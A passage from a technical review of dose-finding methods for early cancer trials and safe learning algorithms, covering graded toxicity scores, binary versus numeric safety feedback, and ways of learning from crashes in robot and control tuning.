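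Yuan, Chappell and Bailey (2007) warned in *The Continual Reassessment Method for Multiple Toxicity Grades* that reducing grades to "DLT or not" may work badly for severe and possibly irreversible damage to the kidneys, liver or nerves, and for toxicities that last a long time. Grades reflect some of these differences, but they don't measure reversibility directly. A life-threatening fall in white blood cells often reverses within weeks, whereas moderate nerve damage can last for years. That may be one reason protocols set a higher threshold for counting blood toxicities as dose-limiting. An investigator who wants to limit irreversible harm to patients needs to record how long each side effect lasts as well as its grade.

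Ezzalfani and colleagues point out that a DLT count also ignores moderate side effects and the number of side effects a patient has, because only the worst grade counts. These omissions have become more serious as cancer treatment has moved from traditional chemotherapy to drugs aimed at specific molecules, which more often cause several moderate side effects than a single DLT. Liu and colleagues cite a trial of ceritinib, a lung cancer drug, in which grade 1 and 2 side effects at 750 mg led to extra medication, interruptions of treatment or lower doses. None of these side effects would have counted as a DLT, but the investigators reduced the dose to 450 mg, which produced similar levels of the drug in the body and a better safety profile.

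### Designs that use grades

Most of these designs extend an older method that uses only DLTs. The best known of these older methods is the continual reassessment method (CRM), which fits a curve of DLT probability against dose, usually with one adjustable parameter. The investigators refit the curve after each group of patients and give the next group the dose whose estimated DLT probability is closest to the target.

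Yuan and colleagues' version, the quasi-CRM, converts each patient's grade into a score from 0 to 1 and treats the score as a fraction of an event. If a patient scores 0.4 and the curve gives the value π at that patient's dose, the patient contributes π^0.4 × (1 − π)^0.6 to the likelihood. Ezzalfani and colleagues' quasi-likelihood CRM uses the same formula but has no prior distribution for the curve's parameter. Investigators can start fitting the curve as soon as one patient has even a mild side effect, whereas with a DLT-only version without a prior they must wait for the first DLT.

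To get a score, physicians assign a weight to each grade of each type of toxicity. In Ezzalfani and colleagues' example, grade 3 kidney toxicity, grade 3 nerve toxicity and grade 4 blood toxicity each get a weight of 1, while grade 4 kidney and nerve toxicities each get 1.5. The patient's score is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a patient with grade 4 toxicity of all three types scores √(1.5² + 1.5² + 1²), or about 2.34. Dividing by 2.5 puts every score between 0 and 1.

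An older measure, the total toxicity burden, adds the weights. Three milder side effects with weights of 0.5 add up to 1.5, the same as one grade 4 kidney toxicity. With the square-root formula, the three together score only 0.87, while the life-threatening kidney toxicity still scores 1.5. Neither formula is objectively correct, because each depends on a judgment about how harms combine.

The generalized Bayesian optimal interval design (gBOIN) assigns doses without fitting a curve. As *An adaptive gBOIN design with shrinkage boundaries for phase I dose-finding trials* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) explains, investigators choose a target, a value that would be too low and a value that would be too toxic. The design uses these values to set two boundaries that minimize the probability of a wrong decision when all three values are equally likely. The next group gets a higher dose if the mean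 score at the current dose is below the lower boundary, and a lower dose if it is above the upper boundary. With a target of 0.30, 0.18 as too low and 0.42 as too toxic, the boundaries are about 0.236 and 0.359.

Suppose the physicians score anything milder than grade 2 as 0, grade 2 as one third, grade 3 as two thirds and grade 4 as 1. In the table, the same boundaries apply to the proportion of DLTs and to the mean score in a group of three patients.

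| Patients' worst grades | DLTs | Decision from DLTs | Mean score | Decision from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 of 3 | Raise | 0.33 | Repeat |
| 0, 0, 3 | 1 of 3 | Repeat | 0.22 | Raise |
| 0, 0, 4 | 1 of 3 | Repeat | 0.33 | Repeat |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 of 3 | Repeat | 0.44 | Lower |

Using grades makes the trial more cautious in some cases and less cautious in others. Three moderate side effects now keep the dose unchanged, but a single grade 3 event no longer does. The size of the excess hardly affects these decisions, since the dose drops by one level whether the mean score is 0.40 or 0.90, but it matters more to the rule that removes doses altogether. Mu and colleagues calculate the probability of exceeding the target for these scores with the same uniform prior as before. If three of six patients have grade 4 events and the rest have none, the probability that the mean score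 exceeds 0.30 is about 0.87. If the three events are grade 3, it is about 0.65. A DLT count would give 0.87 in both cases.

A target of 0.30 for a mean score does not mean the same thing as a DLT rate of 0.30, so physicians have to set it separately. Ezzalfani and colleagues asked an expert clinician whether to raise, repeat or lower the dose for imaginary groups of three patients. The groups for which the expert would repeat the dose had mean scores from 0.24 to 0.32, and the target became 0.28. One of these groups had one DLT and another had none. The traditional "3+3" rule raises the dose if none of three patients has a DLT, so it would have raised the dose for the group with none.

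Liu and colleagues' PoD-BIN sets its limit on a simpler toxicity burden, which is the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) plus a fraction of the probability of a mild or moderate toxicity. In their simulations the fraction was 0.15, and investigators would repeat a dose if its estimated burden was between 0.15 and 0.35. One DLT among three patients gives an estimate of 0.33, so they would repeat the dose. If one of the other two patients also has a grade 1 or 2 side effect, the estimate rises to 0.38 and they would lower the dose.

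Another approach uses a proportional-odds model, which assumes that a higher dose multiplies the odds of reaching or exceeding each toxicity grade by the same factor. Suppose that at some dose half of the patients have a toxicity of grade 2 or worse and 20% have a DLT, giving odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. If a higher dose doubles the odds, the figures become 67% and 33%. Investigators can then use the more frequent grade 2 events to predict the rarer DLTs. This works badly for a drug whose moderate and severe side effects have different causes, such as one that might give almost everyone a mild rash at any dose but damage the liver only at high doses. *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2024) uses such a model to raise doses more cautiously, with a smaller increase after a patient whose worst toxicity was grade 2 than after one whose worst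 was grade 1.

Many of the graded designs add detail only about toxicities below the DLT threshold. Tighiouart and Rogatko add grade 2 to the usual DLT indicator, and PoD-BIN puts all DLTs in one category, so a death raises the burden by as much as a reversible grade 3 event. Weighted scores do separate grade 3 from grade 4. Ezzalfani and colleagues deliberately leave grade 5 (death) off their scale, so their score does not cover the worst outcome. They leave it out because the safety committee and the physicians need to interpret a death and decide whether the trial should continue. This seems right, particularly in a first-in-human trial, where a death may reveal a danger that the model did not include.

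### How much grades improve a trial

Finding out what grades add requires comparing a graded design with a similar one that uses only DLTs. Iasonos, Zohar and O'Quigley (2011) made this comparison by simulation for the CRM in *Incorporating lower grade toxicity information into dose finding designs*. They found significant gains from using lower grades in the first stage of a two-stage trial, before the investigators start fitting a curve. Using grades throughout the trial, with an explicit model linking low-grade toxicities to DLTs, brought only modest improvements, even when the model had the correct parameters.

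Overall, using grades increased the number of patients treated at the maximum tolerated dose by about 5%, or one or two patients at most in a trial of 30. It also made the estimate of that dose slightly more precise. Iasonos and colleagues had hoped for more, but they found no case where grades made the CRM worse, and they recommend that investigators consider using them.

Two things probably explain the small gain. If the target is still a DLT rate, data on moderate side effects improve the estimate only through their assumed connection with DLTs. Investigators also choose from a handful of doses, so a slightly better estimate often leads to the same choice.

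Liu and colleagues report much larger differences, but both of the designs they compared use grades. The other design was the time-to-event CRM with multiple constraints. Lee, Ursino and colleagues developed it in *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* (2017) to limit DLTs and moderate toxicities separately. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials of up to 30 patients in each of six scenarios, with five doses. The table leaves out the sixth scenario, where the correct doses differ under the two designs' definitions.

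| Scenario | Correct dose chosen: PoD-BIN | Correct dose chosen: Lee and colleagues' design | Patients above the correct dose: PoD-BIN | Patients above the correct dose: Lee and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 65% | 15% | 43% |
| 2 | 86% | 69% | 13% | 45% |
| 3 | 81% | 73% | 10% | 27% |
| 4 | 78% | 65% | 12% | 26% |
| 5 | 61% | 66% | 23% | 33% |

In the second scenario, about 4 patients out of 30 received too high a dose with PoD-BIN, compared with more than 13 under the other design. However, much of this large reduction may have little to do with the use of grades. Liu and colleagues ran PoD-BIN on its most cautious settings, which pause enrolment whenever results still to come could change a decision to raise or repeat the dose. They also set a stricter limit. Both designs aimed at 0.25, but for PoD-BIN this figure covered mild and moderate toxicities as well as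 DLTs. If 40% of patients have a mild or moderate toxicity, that uses up 0.06 and leaves 0.19 for DLTs. Lee and colleagues' design kept the full 0.25 for DLTs and allowed half of all patients to have some toxicity.

Ezzalfani and colleagues' design found the correct dose in 80% to 90% of simulated trials with 36 patients, across eight scenarios. They compared it with three other designs that used the same toxicity score, and one of these, the quasi-CRM, did about as well. Mu and colleagues tested a modified gBOIN against the original. These results help investigators choose a design once they have decided to use grades, but they can't show whether using grades is worthwhile.

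Small differences between designs may also be noise. Sweeting, Slade and colleagues (2024), in *Potential outcome simulation for efficient head-to-head comparison of adaptive dose-finding designs*, note that the gains from one design over another are often marginal and not always clearly real. With 1,000 independent trials per design and a correct-selection rate around 70%, the margin of error on a difference is about 4 percentage points. The 17-point gap in the second scenario far exceeds that margin, while the 5-point gap in the fifth only just exceeds it.

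Sweeting and colleagues solve this by generating each simulated patient's outcome at every dose beforehand and testing both designs on the same patients. In one comparison of two similar designs, this method needed only about one thirtieth as many simulated trials for the same precision. It would be a good way to settle what grades add, since a DLT-only design and a graded one could treat identical patients.

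### Choosing the weights

Somebody has to choose the weights, as with grades of harmful content. Liu and colleagues leave this to physicians, who should agree on the weights when they design the trial. With a weight of 0.2, five mild or moderate toxicities count as much harm as one DLT, and with the weight of 0.15 that Liu and colleagues use in their simulations, it takes more than six.

The choice of weight can change which dose a trial recommends. In Liu and colleagues' sixth scenario, the DLT probability rises from 0.04 at the lowest dose to 0.15 at the highest, and the probability of a mild or moderate toxicity rises from 0.19 to 0.35. If a mild or moderate toxicity has a weight of 0.15 relative to a DLT, the highest dose has a burden of 0.20, the closest to the target of 0.25. With a weight of 0.5, the fourth dose would be closest, at 0.27. If the two counted equally, the lowest dose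 would be closest, at 0.23. Few physicians would weight them equally, but a weight of 0.5 is plausible for a drug that patients will take every day for years.

A trial team can test this sensitivity before enrolling anyone by rerunning its simulations with the weights that different physicians propose. It would make sense to ask patients too. Numb fingers matter more to a violinist than to most people, and someone with advanced cancer may accept a serious risk for a chance of benefit but resent months of nausea.

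### Learning algorithms for dose finding

Machine learning researchers have also designed algorithms for these trials, usually with efficacy as a second outcome. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, present one called Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation (SEEDA). For each patient, it receives yes-or-no reports on whether the drug worked and whether it was toxic. It fits a one-parameter curve to the toxicity reports, works out which doses are admissible, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of efficacy.

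SEEDA is much less strict than a no-violation algorithm. Its formula for the admissible set adds the margin for uncertainty to the curve's parameter, and a larger parameter means lower toxicity, so a dose stays in the set as long as it could plausibly be safe. Shen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of patients who receive unsafe doses, and this bound does not grow with the size of the trial. But it can be large compared with a real trial. For each unsafe dose, it includes a term of 1/(2ε²), where ε is a constant in the proof, and this term is 50 patients when ε = 0.1.

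The limit applies to the average toxicity over the whole trial. If 100 patients receive a dose with a DLT probability of 0.10 and 50 receive one with a probability of 0.80, the average is 0.33, which is within the limit of 0.35 that Shen and colleagues use in their experiments. As with the revenue limit in *Conservative Bandits*, good results for some people offset harm to others.

SEEDA also starts by treating one patient at each dose, including the highest. Chien and colleagues say that methods with such an unsafe start cannot be used in practice. Another obstacle is that Shen and colleagues simulated trials of 900 patients, in 300 groups of three, which is roughly ten times as many as in a typical early trial. They report that SEEDA found the best dose more often than competing designs and with fewer patients, but a trial team would want to see this result in trials of 30 or 60 patients.

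Chien and colleagues' algorithm, SAFE-T, gives the first patients the lowest dose and never skips a dose level. It allows a dose only if a pessimistic estimate of its toxicity is within the limit. If no dose qualifies, it gives the lowest one, and it ends the trial after a set number of such cases. An algorithm can therefore try to avoid violations altogether using only yes-or-no reports, although its guarantee depends on the lowest dose being safe and the model being correct.

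*No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) instead assumes a numeric reading, with drug trials as a motivating example. An action consists of s, the dose of one drug on a scale from 0 to 1, and x, which can represent the doses of other drugs or a patient's characteristics. After each round, the algorithm receives separate noisy readings of toxicity, g(s, x), and efficacy. It must, with high probability, keep g(s, x) ≤ h in every round.

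Losalka and Scarlett's main assumption is that toxicity always rises with the dose s, at no less than a known minimum rate. Efficacy does not have to rise with the dose. A dose of zero is safe for every combination x of the other drugs. If the algorithm certifies 20 mg as safe for some combination, all lower doses are safe for it too, so the algorithm needs to track only the highest certified dose for each x. It discards combinations that cannot be the best and raises the certified dose only where a higher one might improve efficacy. Losalka and Scarlett prove that the average loss per round, compared with the best safe action, shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue.

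The assumption about toxicity is familiar in dose finding. Sweeting and colleagues describe a stronger form that most phase I studies adopt, in which a patient who has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) at one dose would also have had one at any higher dose. A violation at one dose is therefore also evidence about every higher dose, which must be at least as toxic.

The numeric reading is harder to reconcile with real trials. If g is the DLT probability, a trial records 0 or 1 for each patient, not g plus a small error. That record can still be written as g plus noise, and the noise satisfies the usual technical condition because it is bounded. But at a DLT probability of 0.30, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.46, which is larger than the limit. An algorithm that certifies a dose only when it is nearly sure the dose is safe could run out of patients before it reached doses far above zero.

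Alternatively, g could be a laboratory measurement on a continuous scale. Mu and colleagues' work began with a trial in children with solid tumours that had such an outcome, the area under the curve (AUC), which normally measures the body's exposure to a drug over time. The extent of a violation is then easy to calculate for each patient. But exposure is a proxy for harm, and two children with the same exposure may fare very differently, so a trial team that adopts a limit of this kind still has to count DLTs.

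### Harm that appears late or goes unreported

A grade covers only the toxicity that occurs during the observation period, which in most trials is the first cycle of treatment, although patients may have many more. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* cites a review of 445 patients in 36 phase I trials, in which 57% of the grade 3 and 4 toxicities occurred after the first cycle. Half of the patients had their worst toxicity after the first cycle. A dose with a first-cycle dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) rate of 0.25 can therefore meet a limit of 0.30 and still seriously harm many more patients over the full course.

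Lee and colleagues illustrate their design with a trial of the cancer drug erlotinib, where few patients had dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) but a significant number stopped treatment in later cycles because of moderate toxicities. Following each group for several months before choosing the next dose would capture these later effects, but it would make trials very slow.

Time-to-event designs avoid some of the delay by using incomplete results. A patient who is halfway through the observation period without a DLT counts as roughly half of a complete observation. If the DLT probability is 0.30 and DLTs are equally likely at any time during the period, that patient's remaining risk has fallen to about 0.18. PoD-BIN uses similar calculations to find the probability that complete data would lead to each decision, and pauses the trial if raising or repeating the dose looks too risky. Even on the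 most cautious settings, its simulated trials were on average at least 50 days shorter than trials that waited for every result.

The weights depend on an assumption about when toxicities occur. If DLTs come mostly near the end of the period, a patient who is well at the halfway point provides little information about the dose's safety, and counting that patient as half an observation makes the dose look safer than it is. The review *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* found 23 publications on designs for late toxicity in a search from November 2020, but only six designs that investigators had used in published trials.

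Investigators can also miss harm that is present from the start, because a CTCAE grade is normally a clinician's judgment. Clinicians can measure liver enzymes, but they have to ask about fatigue, nausea or pain, and they may record less than the patient feels. The National Cancer Institute has a companion questionnaire, PRO-CTCAE, in which patients report how often a symptom occurs, how severe it is and how much it interferes with daily life. Their answers describe moderate harm over time in more detail. The questionnaire has the same weakness as a survey of a recommender's users, because patients who are too ill to answer or have left the trial are missing from the data.

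In its 2024 guidance on dosing for cancer drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration advises companies to compare several doses, preferably with patients assigned at random, instead of defaulting to the maximum tolerated dose. It also asks them to consider lower-grade symptoms and how well patients tolerate a drug over a longer period, and it supports using patients' own reports for this.

A randomized comparison gives a better estimate of how much worse one dose is than another, but the estimate is still imprecise. Suppose 40 patients receive each of two doses, and side effects force 45% of those on the higher dose to reduce or stop treatment, compared with 20% on the lower dose. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points.

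## How much the size of a violation adds to a yes-or-no report

People often discard numeric readings even when they have them. Clinical trials measure blood pressure, heart rate and blood chemistry at regular visits, but according to *Improving analysis practice of continuous adverse event outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, investigators typically reduce these readings to "normal" or "abnormal". One reason to do this is that clear thresholds make diagnoses easier to reproduce. How much the investigators lose by it depends on how far the true value is from the limit and on what they want to learn.

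### What survives when only "above" or "below" is kept

Suppose a numeric reading y equals the true value g plus Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ. Fisher information measures how much can be learned about g from one observation. It is high if a small change in g would noticeably change the probabilities of the possible observations. For large n, the best estimate of g from n independent observations has a variance of about 1/(nI), where I is the Fisher information of one observation.

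For a numeric reading, the log-likelihood is −(y − g)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its slope with respect to g is (y − g)/σ², and the variance of that slope, 1/σ², is the Fisher information.

Now suppose the observer learns only whether y was above the limit h. Let d = (g − h)/σ be the distance from the limit in noise standard deviations. The probability of "above" is Φ(d), the chance that a standard normal variable is less than d. A small change in g changes this probability at the rate φ(d)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. For a yes-or-no observation, the Fisher information is the square of that rate divided by the probability of "above" times the probability of "below". Dividing by 1/σ² gives the share that survives:

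share = φ(d)² / [Φ(d) × (1 − Φ(d))]

At the limit, d = 0, φ(0) = 1/√(2π) and both probabilities are one half, so the share is (1/2π)/(1/4) = 2/π.

| Distance of the true value above the limit | Chance of an "above" report | Share of information kept | Reports needed to match 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 noise standard deviation | 84% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 13% | 763 |
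| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

The shares are the same at equal distances below the limit. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) derives the value at the limit, and *A Lower Bound for the Fisher Information Measure* (2013) gives an equivalent formula for any threshold. The loss at the limit matches one known from clinical trials. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* calculates that a trial comparing average measurements needs 526 patients per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A trial comparing the proportions above a threshold needs about 60% more patients, even with the best threshold.

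Far from the limit, almost every report is the same, so the reports barely distinguish a large violation from a larger one. If the limit is 1.0, the noise standard deviation is 0.2 and the true value is 1.4, then 25 numeric readings give a standard error of 0.04, and the operator can estimate the extent at about 0.4, give or take 0.08. For 25 yes-or-no reports, the formula gives a standard error of 0.11, which is optimistic because there is a 56% chance that all 25 reports are "above". The operator could then conclude with 95% confidence that the extent is at least 0.24, but would have no upper bound.

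A more precise instrument can make a yes-or-no report less informative. If the noise in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, a numeric reading carries four times as much information as before, but a yes-or-no report carries about one fifty-eighth as much. The true value is now four standard deviations from the limit, so the report is almost always the same.

The calculation also assumes that σ is known. If it isn't, the reports give only the ratio of the extent to σ. For example, if 84% of reports are "above", the extent could be 0.2 with a σ of 0.2, or 2 with a σ of 2. Repeated numeric readings would give both the extent and σ.

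How much information a yes-or-no report keeps also depends on the shape of the noise. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, study a family of symmetric noise distributions that includes the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. Their formula implies that with Laplace noise, a yes-or-no report keeps all the information when the true value is at the limit, but only about 3% when it is two standard deviations away from it. The 64% figure is therefore specific to Gaussian noise, but the information kept falls steeply away from the limit in both cases.

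Kipnis and Duchi also show that an observer who can choose the threshold can avoid most of the loss by making a rough estimate from some early reports and moving the threshold there. One move is enough to reach the 64% figure in a large sample, wherever the true value is. The reporting threshold can differ from the safety limit, which normally has to stay fixed. In the example, a laboratory that can send only one bit per sample would do better to report whether the reading exceeded 1.4 than whether it exceeded 1.0.

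The operator can still learn from 25 "above" reports out of 25 that the action is unsafe, and needs nothing more if the only goal is to avoid repeating it. The size of the violation matters to someone who has to weigh the harm or wants to predict what other actions would do.

### Predicting actions that nobody has tried

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) illustrates the second use with a safety function known to be linear and observed in two clusters, one safe and one unsafe. The boundary could lie anywhere between the clusters if the observations are yes-or-no labels, but a line fitted to numeric readings locates it closely. This holds in their example even though the readings are noisy and the labels are exact.

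A dosing example shows how much of the improvement comes from the violations. Suppose toxicity is 0.02 per milligram and the limit is 1.0, so the highest safe dose is 50 mg. Investigators know the relation is a straight line but not which one. They have results at 10, 20 and 30 mg, all safe, and at 70, 80 and 90 mg, all unsafe. The noise in a numeric reading has a known standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows where they can place the highest safe dose if the fitted line happens to match the true one. The last two rows are at 95% confidence.

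| Data | Highest safe dose |
|---|---|
| Exact yes-or-no labels at all six doses | 30 to 70 mg |
| Numbers at the safe doses, labels at the unsafe ones | 42 to 66 mg |
| Numbers at all six doses | 48 to 52 mg |

The numbers from the safe side alone let the investigators certify 42 mg instead of 30 mg. This is the more important gain for a no-violation algorithm, which is designed to collect only safe readings. Knowing the size of the violations then shrinks the uncertain range from 24 mg to 4 mg.

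That second gain depends on the straight line continuing above the limit, though. If toxicity rises three times as fast above 50 mg, the unsafe readings become 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, and the best-fitting line crosses the limit at 35 mg, which errs on the side of caution. If toxicity nearly levels off above the limit instead, with readings of 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20, the line crosses at 68 mg, and the investigators would certify a dose that is far too high. In both cases, exact labels would still have placed the crossing between 30 and 70 mg. The size of a violation helps most when there is good reason to believe that the same relation holds on both sides of the limit.

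### Getting labels without violations

Bennett and colleagues' main contribution is SABRE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs only yes-or-no labels and, under its assumptions, never takes an unsafe action. In reinforcement learning, each action changes the state the system faces next. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an episode is one run of fixed length.

SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety functions, one of which must be the true one, and a policy that is known to be safe. For a cleaning robot, that policy could be to stay still. It also needs an ordinary learning algorithm that can find a good policy for any reward. The remaining ingredient is a labelling oracle, usually a person, who looks at a state that the system has visited and judges whether a particular action there would be safe. SABRE then proceeds as follows:

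1. It discards every candidate that conflicts with the labels collected so far.
2. It restricts itself to policies that all the remaining candidates classify as safe, plus the policy known to be safe from the start.
3. It looks for states where the candidates disagree about at least one action, and rewards the learning algorithm for reaching them by a permitted policy.
4. It runs the resulting policy for a batch of episodes and records the states visited.
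5. Between episodes, the oracle labels the disputed actions in those states.
6. After several batches with the same permitted policies, SABRE uses the new labels to permit more policies, and starts another cycle.
7. At the end, it switches to the real reward and finds the best permitted policy.

The system never has to take an unsafe action to learn that it is unsafe. For example, a robot can stop near the top of a staircase and take a picture, and its owner can later label "drive forward", which would make it fall, as unsafe. A yes-or-no report after a violation gives the same single bit of information, but someone has to suffer the violation first.

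This also limits SABRE to dangers that a person can recognize beforehand, such as stairs, electrical cords or the owner's possessions. An oncologist can't tell from a patient's records whether 80 mg of a new drug is safe, because the trial is being run to find that out. Similarly, a reviewer for a recommender system can't tell from a video which users will sleep badly after watching it.

Where the oracle exists, it has to provide relatively few labels. In Bennett and colleagues' bounds, reducing the permitted loss of reward from 0.1 to 0.01 takes at least ten times as many episodes but only about twice as many labels. They tested SABRE in a small simulated environment with four actions and episodes of five steps. SABRE first took a low-reward path that revealed the safety function quickly, rather than a high-reward path that revealed it slowly. Over 7,000 episodes it took no unsafe actions,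 queried labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, and ended with a nearly optimal policy. A standard algorithm without safety rules reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions.

The experiment was a proof of concept in an environment that satisfied SABRE's assumptions. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold if the true safety function is missing from the candidates. A wrong label could also invalidate the guarantee, because SABRE would discard the true function in step 1.

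Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object to another assumption, that a safe action is always available. Even a Formula 1 driver cannot avoid hitting a brick wall one metre ahead at 100 km/h. To avoid such states, their algorithm stays close enough to a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed, to keep future actions safe with high probability. The state must change only a little at each step under that conservative policy.

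Wachi and colleagues also allow noisy labels. They model the probability of a "safe" label as increasing with an underlying score, and assume that the probability curve is never flat over the range that matters. Where the curve is nearly flat, labels hardly change as the score changes, which is also why yes-or-no reports are uninformative far from the limit.

### Learning from crashes

In many experiments with machines, the quantity that determines whether the machine fails can be measured only until it fails. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2021) models this case. A successful experiment returns a reward and a numeric safety reading, while a crash returns only the fact that it happened.

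They fit one Gaussian process to both kinds of data. Let l = 1 for a success and l = 0 for a crash, and let 1[·] equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With g as the true safety value at the action taken, the likelihood of one result is:

p(y, l | g) = { 1[g ≤ h] × N(y; g, σ²) }^l × { 1[g > h] }^(1 − l)

For a success, only the first factor remains, which is the usual Gaussian curve for a noisy reading but with all values of g above the limit ruled out. For a crash, only the second remains, which rules out all values up to the limit and treats every value above it as equally likely. Marco and colleagues multiply these likelihoods across all experiments and combine the result with the Gaussian process's prior. The exact result is not Gaussian, so they approximate it with a Gaussian.

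The fitted model estimates how far a crash went past the limit from the prior and the neighbouring successes. Suppose these give g a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 at some action, and the limit is 1.0. If the action causes a crash, ruling out values below 1.0 raises the mean to about 1.1, so the estimated violation is about 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it would have been about 0.26. Each estimate would be the same whether the true value was 1.01 or 50, because the data are the same, so such estimates should not go in a record of harm.

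The model can also estimate the limit, which engineers often don't know, by finding the limit and smoothness settings that together make the data most probable. The limit must be higher than the worst reading from any success. A limit far above that reading would usually make the data improbable, because the curve would have to climb steeply between the successes and the crashes. A prior on the gap between the limit and that reading also keeps the estimate low.

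Marco and colleagues tested the method on three standard optimization problems, with 100 repetitions of 100 experiments each. Exactly half of the search space was safe. The true limit was 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimates came within about 5% of the range but were slightly too high on average, which is the less safe direction for an error. The table gives the average percentage of experiments that were safe.

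| Method | 10 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed high penalty for crashes | 53% | 65% | 70% |
| Penalty equal to the first result | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| Penalty equal to the worst result so far | 51% | 64% | 69% |
| Marco and colleagues' crash model | 78% | 69% | 79% |
| Constrained search, given the limit and the true value at each violation | 93% | 48% | 75% |
| Local search with yes-or-no reports | 86% | 81% | 96% |

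In ten dimensions, the penalties did no better than picking settings at random would have. The crash model avoided many more failures and found better solutions than the penalties on all three problems.

The comparison with constrained search comes closest to testing what the size of a violation is worth. That method used the same rule for choosing experiments, but it received a number after every violation and knew the limit beforehand. It had far fewer violations on the ten-dimensional problem but more on the other two, so the extra information did not guarantee fewer violations. It found better solutions on two of the three problems. Since it had both advantages, the results can't show how much the sizes contributed.

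Among the methods in the table, the local search had the fewest violations on the two smaller problems, even though it used only yes-or-no reports. It stayed near its starting point and so missed better safe regions elsewhere. SafeOpt, a no-violation algorithm, could handle only the two-dimensional problem. It had no violations there, but it never left the safe region where it began. On these problems, how widely an algorithm searched seems to have mattered at least as much as what it observed after a violation.

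Marco and colleagues tested the method on a real four-legged robot learning to jump. High jumps draw a lot of current, and too much causes a voltage drop that shuts down the motors in mid-jump. The safety function was the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors, which the robot could report only if the jump succeeded. The method tuned four control settings over 50 jumps, ten of which failed.

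The best jump came on the 26th attempt, close to the settings that caused failures. It averaged 0.784 m over ten repeats, compared with 0.65 m for the best jump engineers had reported after tuning the same robot by hand. Marco and colleagues describe this as a 34% improvement, which is consistent with measuring height from the robot's resting position of 0.25 m. The model estimated the current limit at 112.34 amperes, and the best jump used about 104.5. They report no independent measurement of the limit, so the estimate's accuracy is unknown, but it is plausible and could serve as a starting point for a safety cut-off.

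### Penalties and invented data

Many engineers handle crashes more simply, by giving the failed experiment a bad score and treating that score as a measurement. But a poorly chosen score can make the model of performance less accurate, even in regions where every experiment succeeded.

Suppose an engineer wants to minimize a machine's cost and has tried the settings 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, with costs of 5, 4 and 3. The setting 0.8 causes a crash, and the engineer records a cost of 100 as a penalty. The simplest smooth curve through all four points is a cubic, and the penalty distorts it even between the settings that worked. At 0.65 the curve predicts a cost of −2.6, when the trend suggests 3.5. At 0.55 it predicts 10.6 instead of 4.5.

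A Gaussian process usually reacts differently, as Stenger and Abel (2022) explain in *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems*. The fitting procedure accommodates the sudden jump by shortening the length scale, which is roughly the distance over which the model treats results as similar. With a common type of Gaussian process and a length scale of 0.3, an exact result at one setting removes about 89% of the variance at a setting 0.1 away. With a length scale of 0.05, it removes about 2%. Each experiment then provides almost no information about nearby settings, across the whole range.

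Stenger and Abel invent a more believable number, which they call a virtual data point. They first fit the model to the successful experiments alone. At each crashed setting, they take the model's predicted cost and add three standard deviations to make it pessimistic. They then adjust the value so that it is clearly worse than the best success but no worse than the worst success. They refit the model with these values included and recalculate all of them after every experiment.

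In the example, suppose the model predicts a cost of 2 at the crashed setting, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The pessimistic value is 4.1, and the adjustment raises it to 5, the worst cost among the successes. A cubic through 5 instead of 100 predicts 3.3 at 0.65, close to the trend. The value of 5 still steers the search away from 0.8, and the model changes little elsewhere.

Another option is to use whatever the machine recorded before it crashed, such as how far a walking robot got before it fell. This preserves some information, since a robot that falls after ten steps probably has better settings than one that falls after the first. But distance measures performance, not harm, and the robot that got further may have been moving faster and hit the ground harder. Stenger and colleagues point out that both this method and a fixed penalty may take considerable expertise to set up so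 that scores change smoothly between successes and crashes.

Stenger and Abel compared virtual data points with these simpler treatments on simulated control problems. The table shows results for one version of Bayesian optimization on the seven problems where crashes occurred. The last two columns show how far the best setting found was from the best known one. Lower is better, and 1 is the typical result of random search.

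| Problem (settings tuned) | Share of settings that crash | Runs | Fixed value or data from before the crash | Virtual data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing robot (2) | 45% | 50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 20% | 50 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Underwater vehicle, path (3) | 52% | 10 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Balancing robot (4) | 45% | 50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Inverted pendulum (4) | 35% | 50 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
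| Underwater vehicle, navigation (4) | 27% | 10 | 1.72 | 1.08 |
| Autonomous driving (5) | 7% | 10 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

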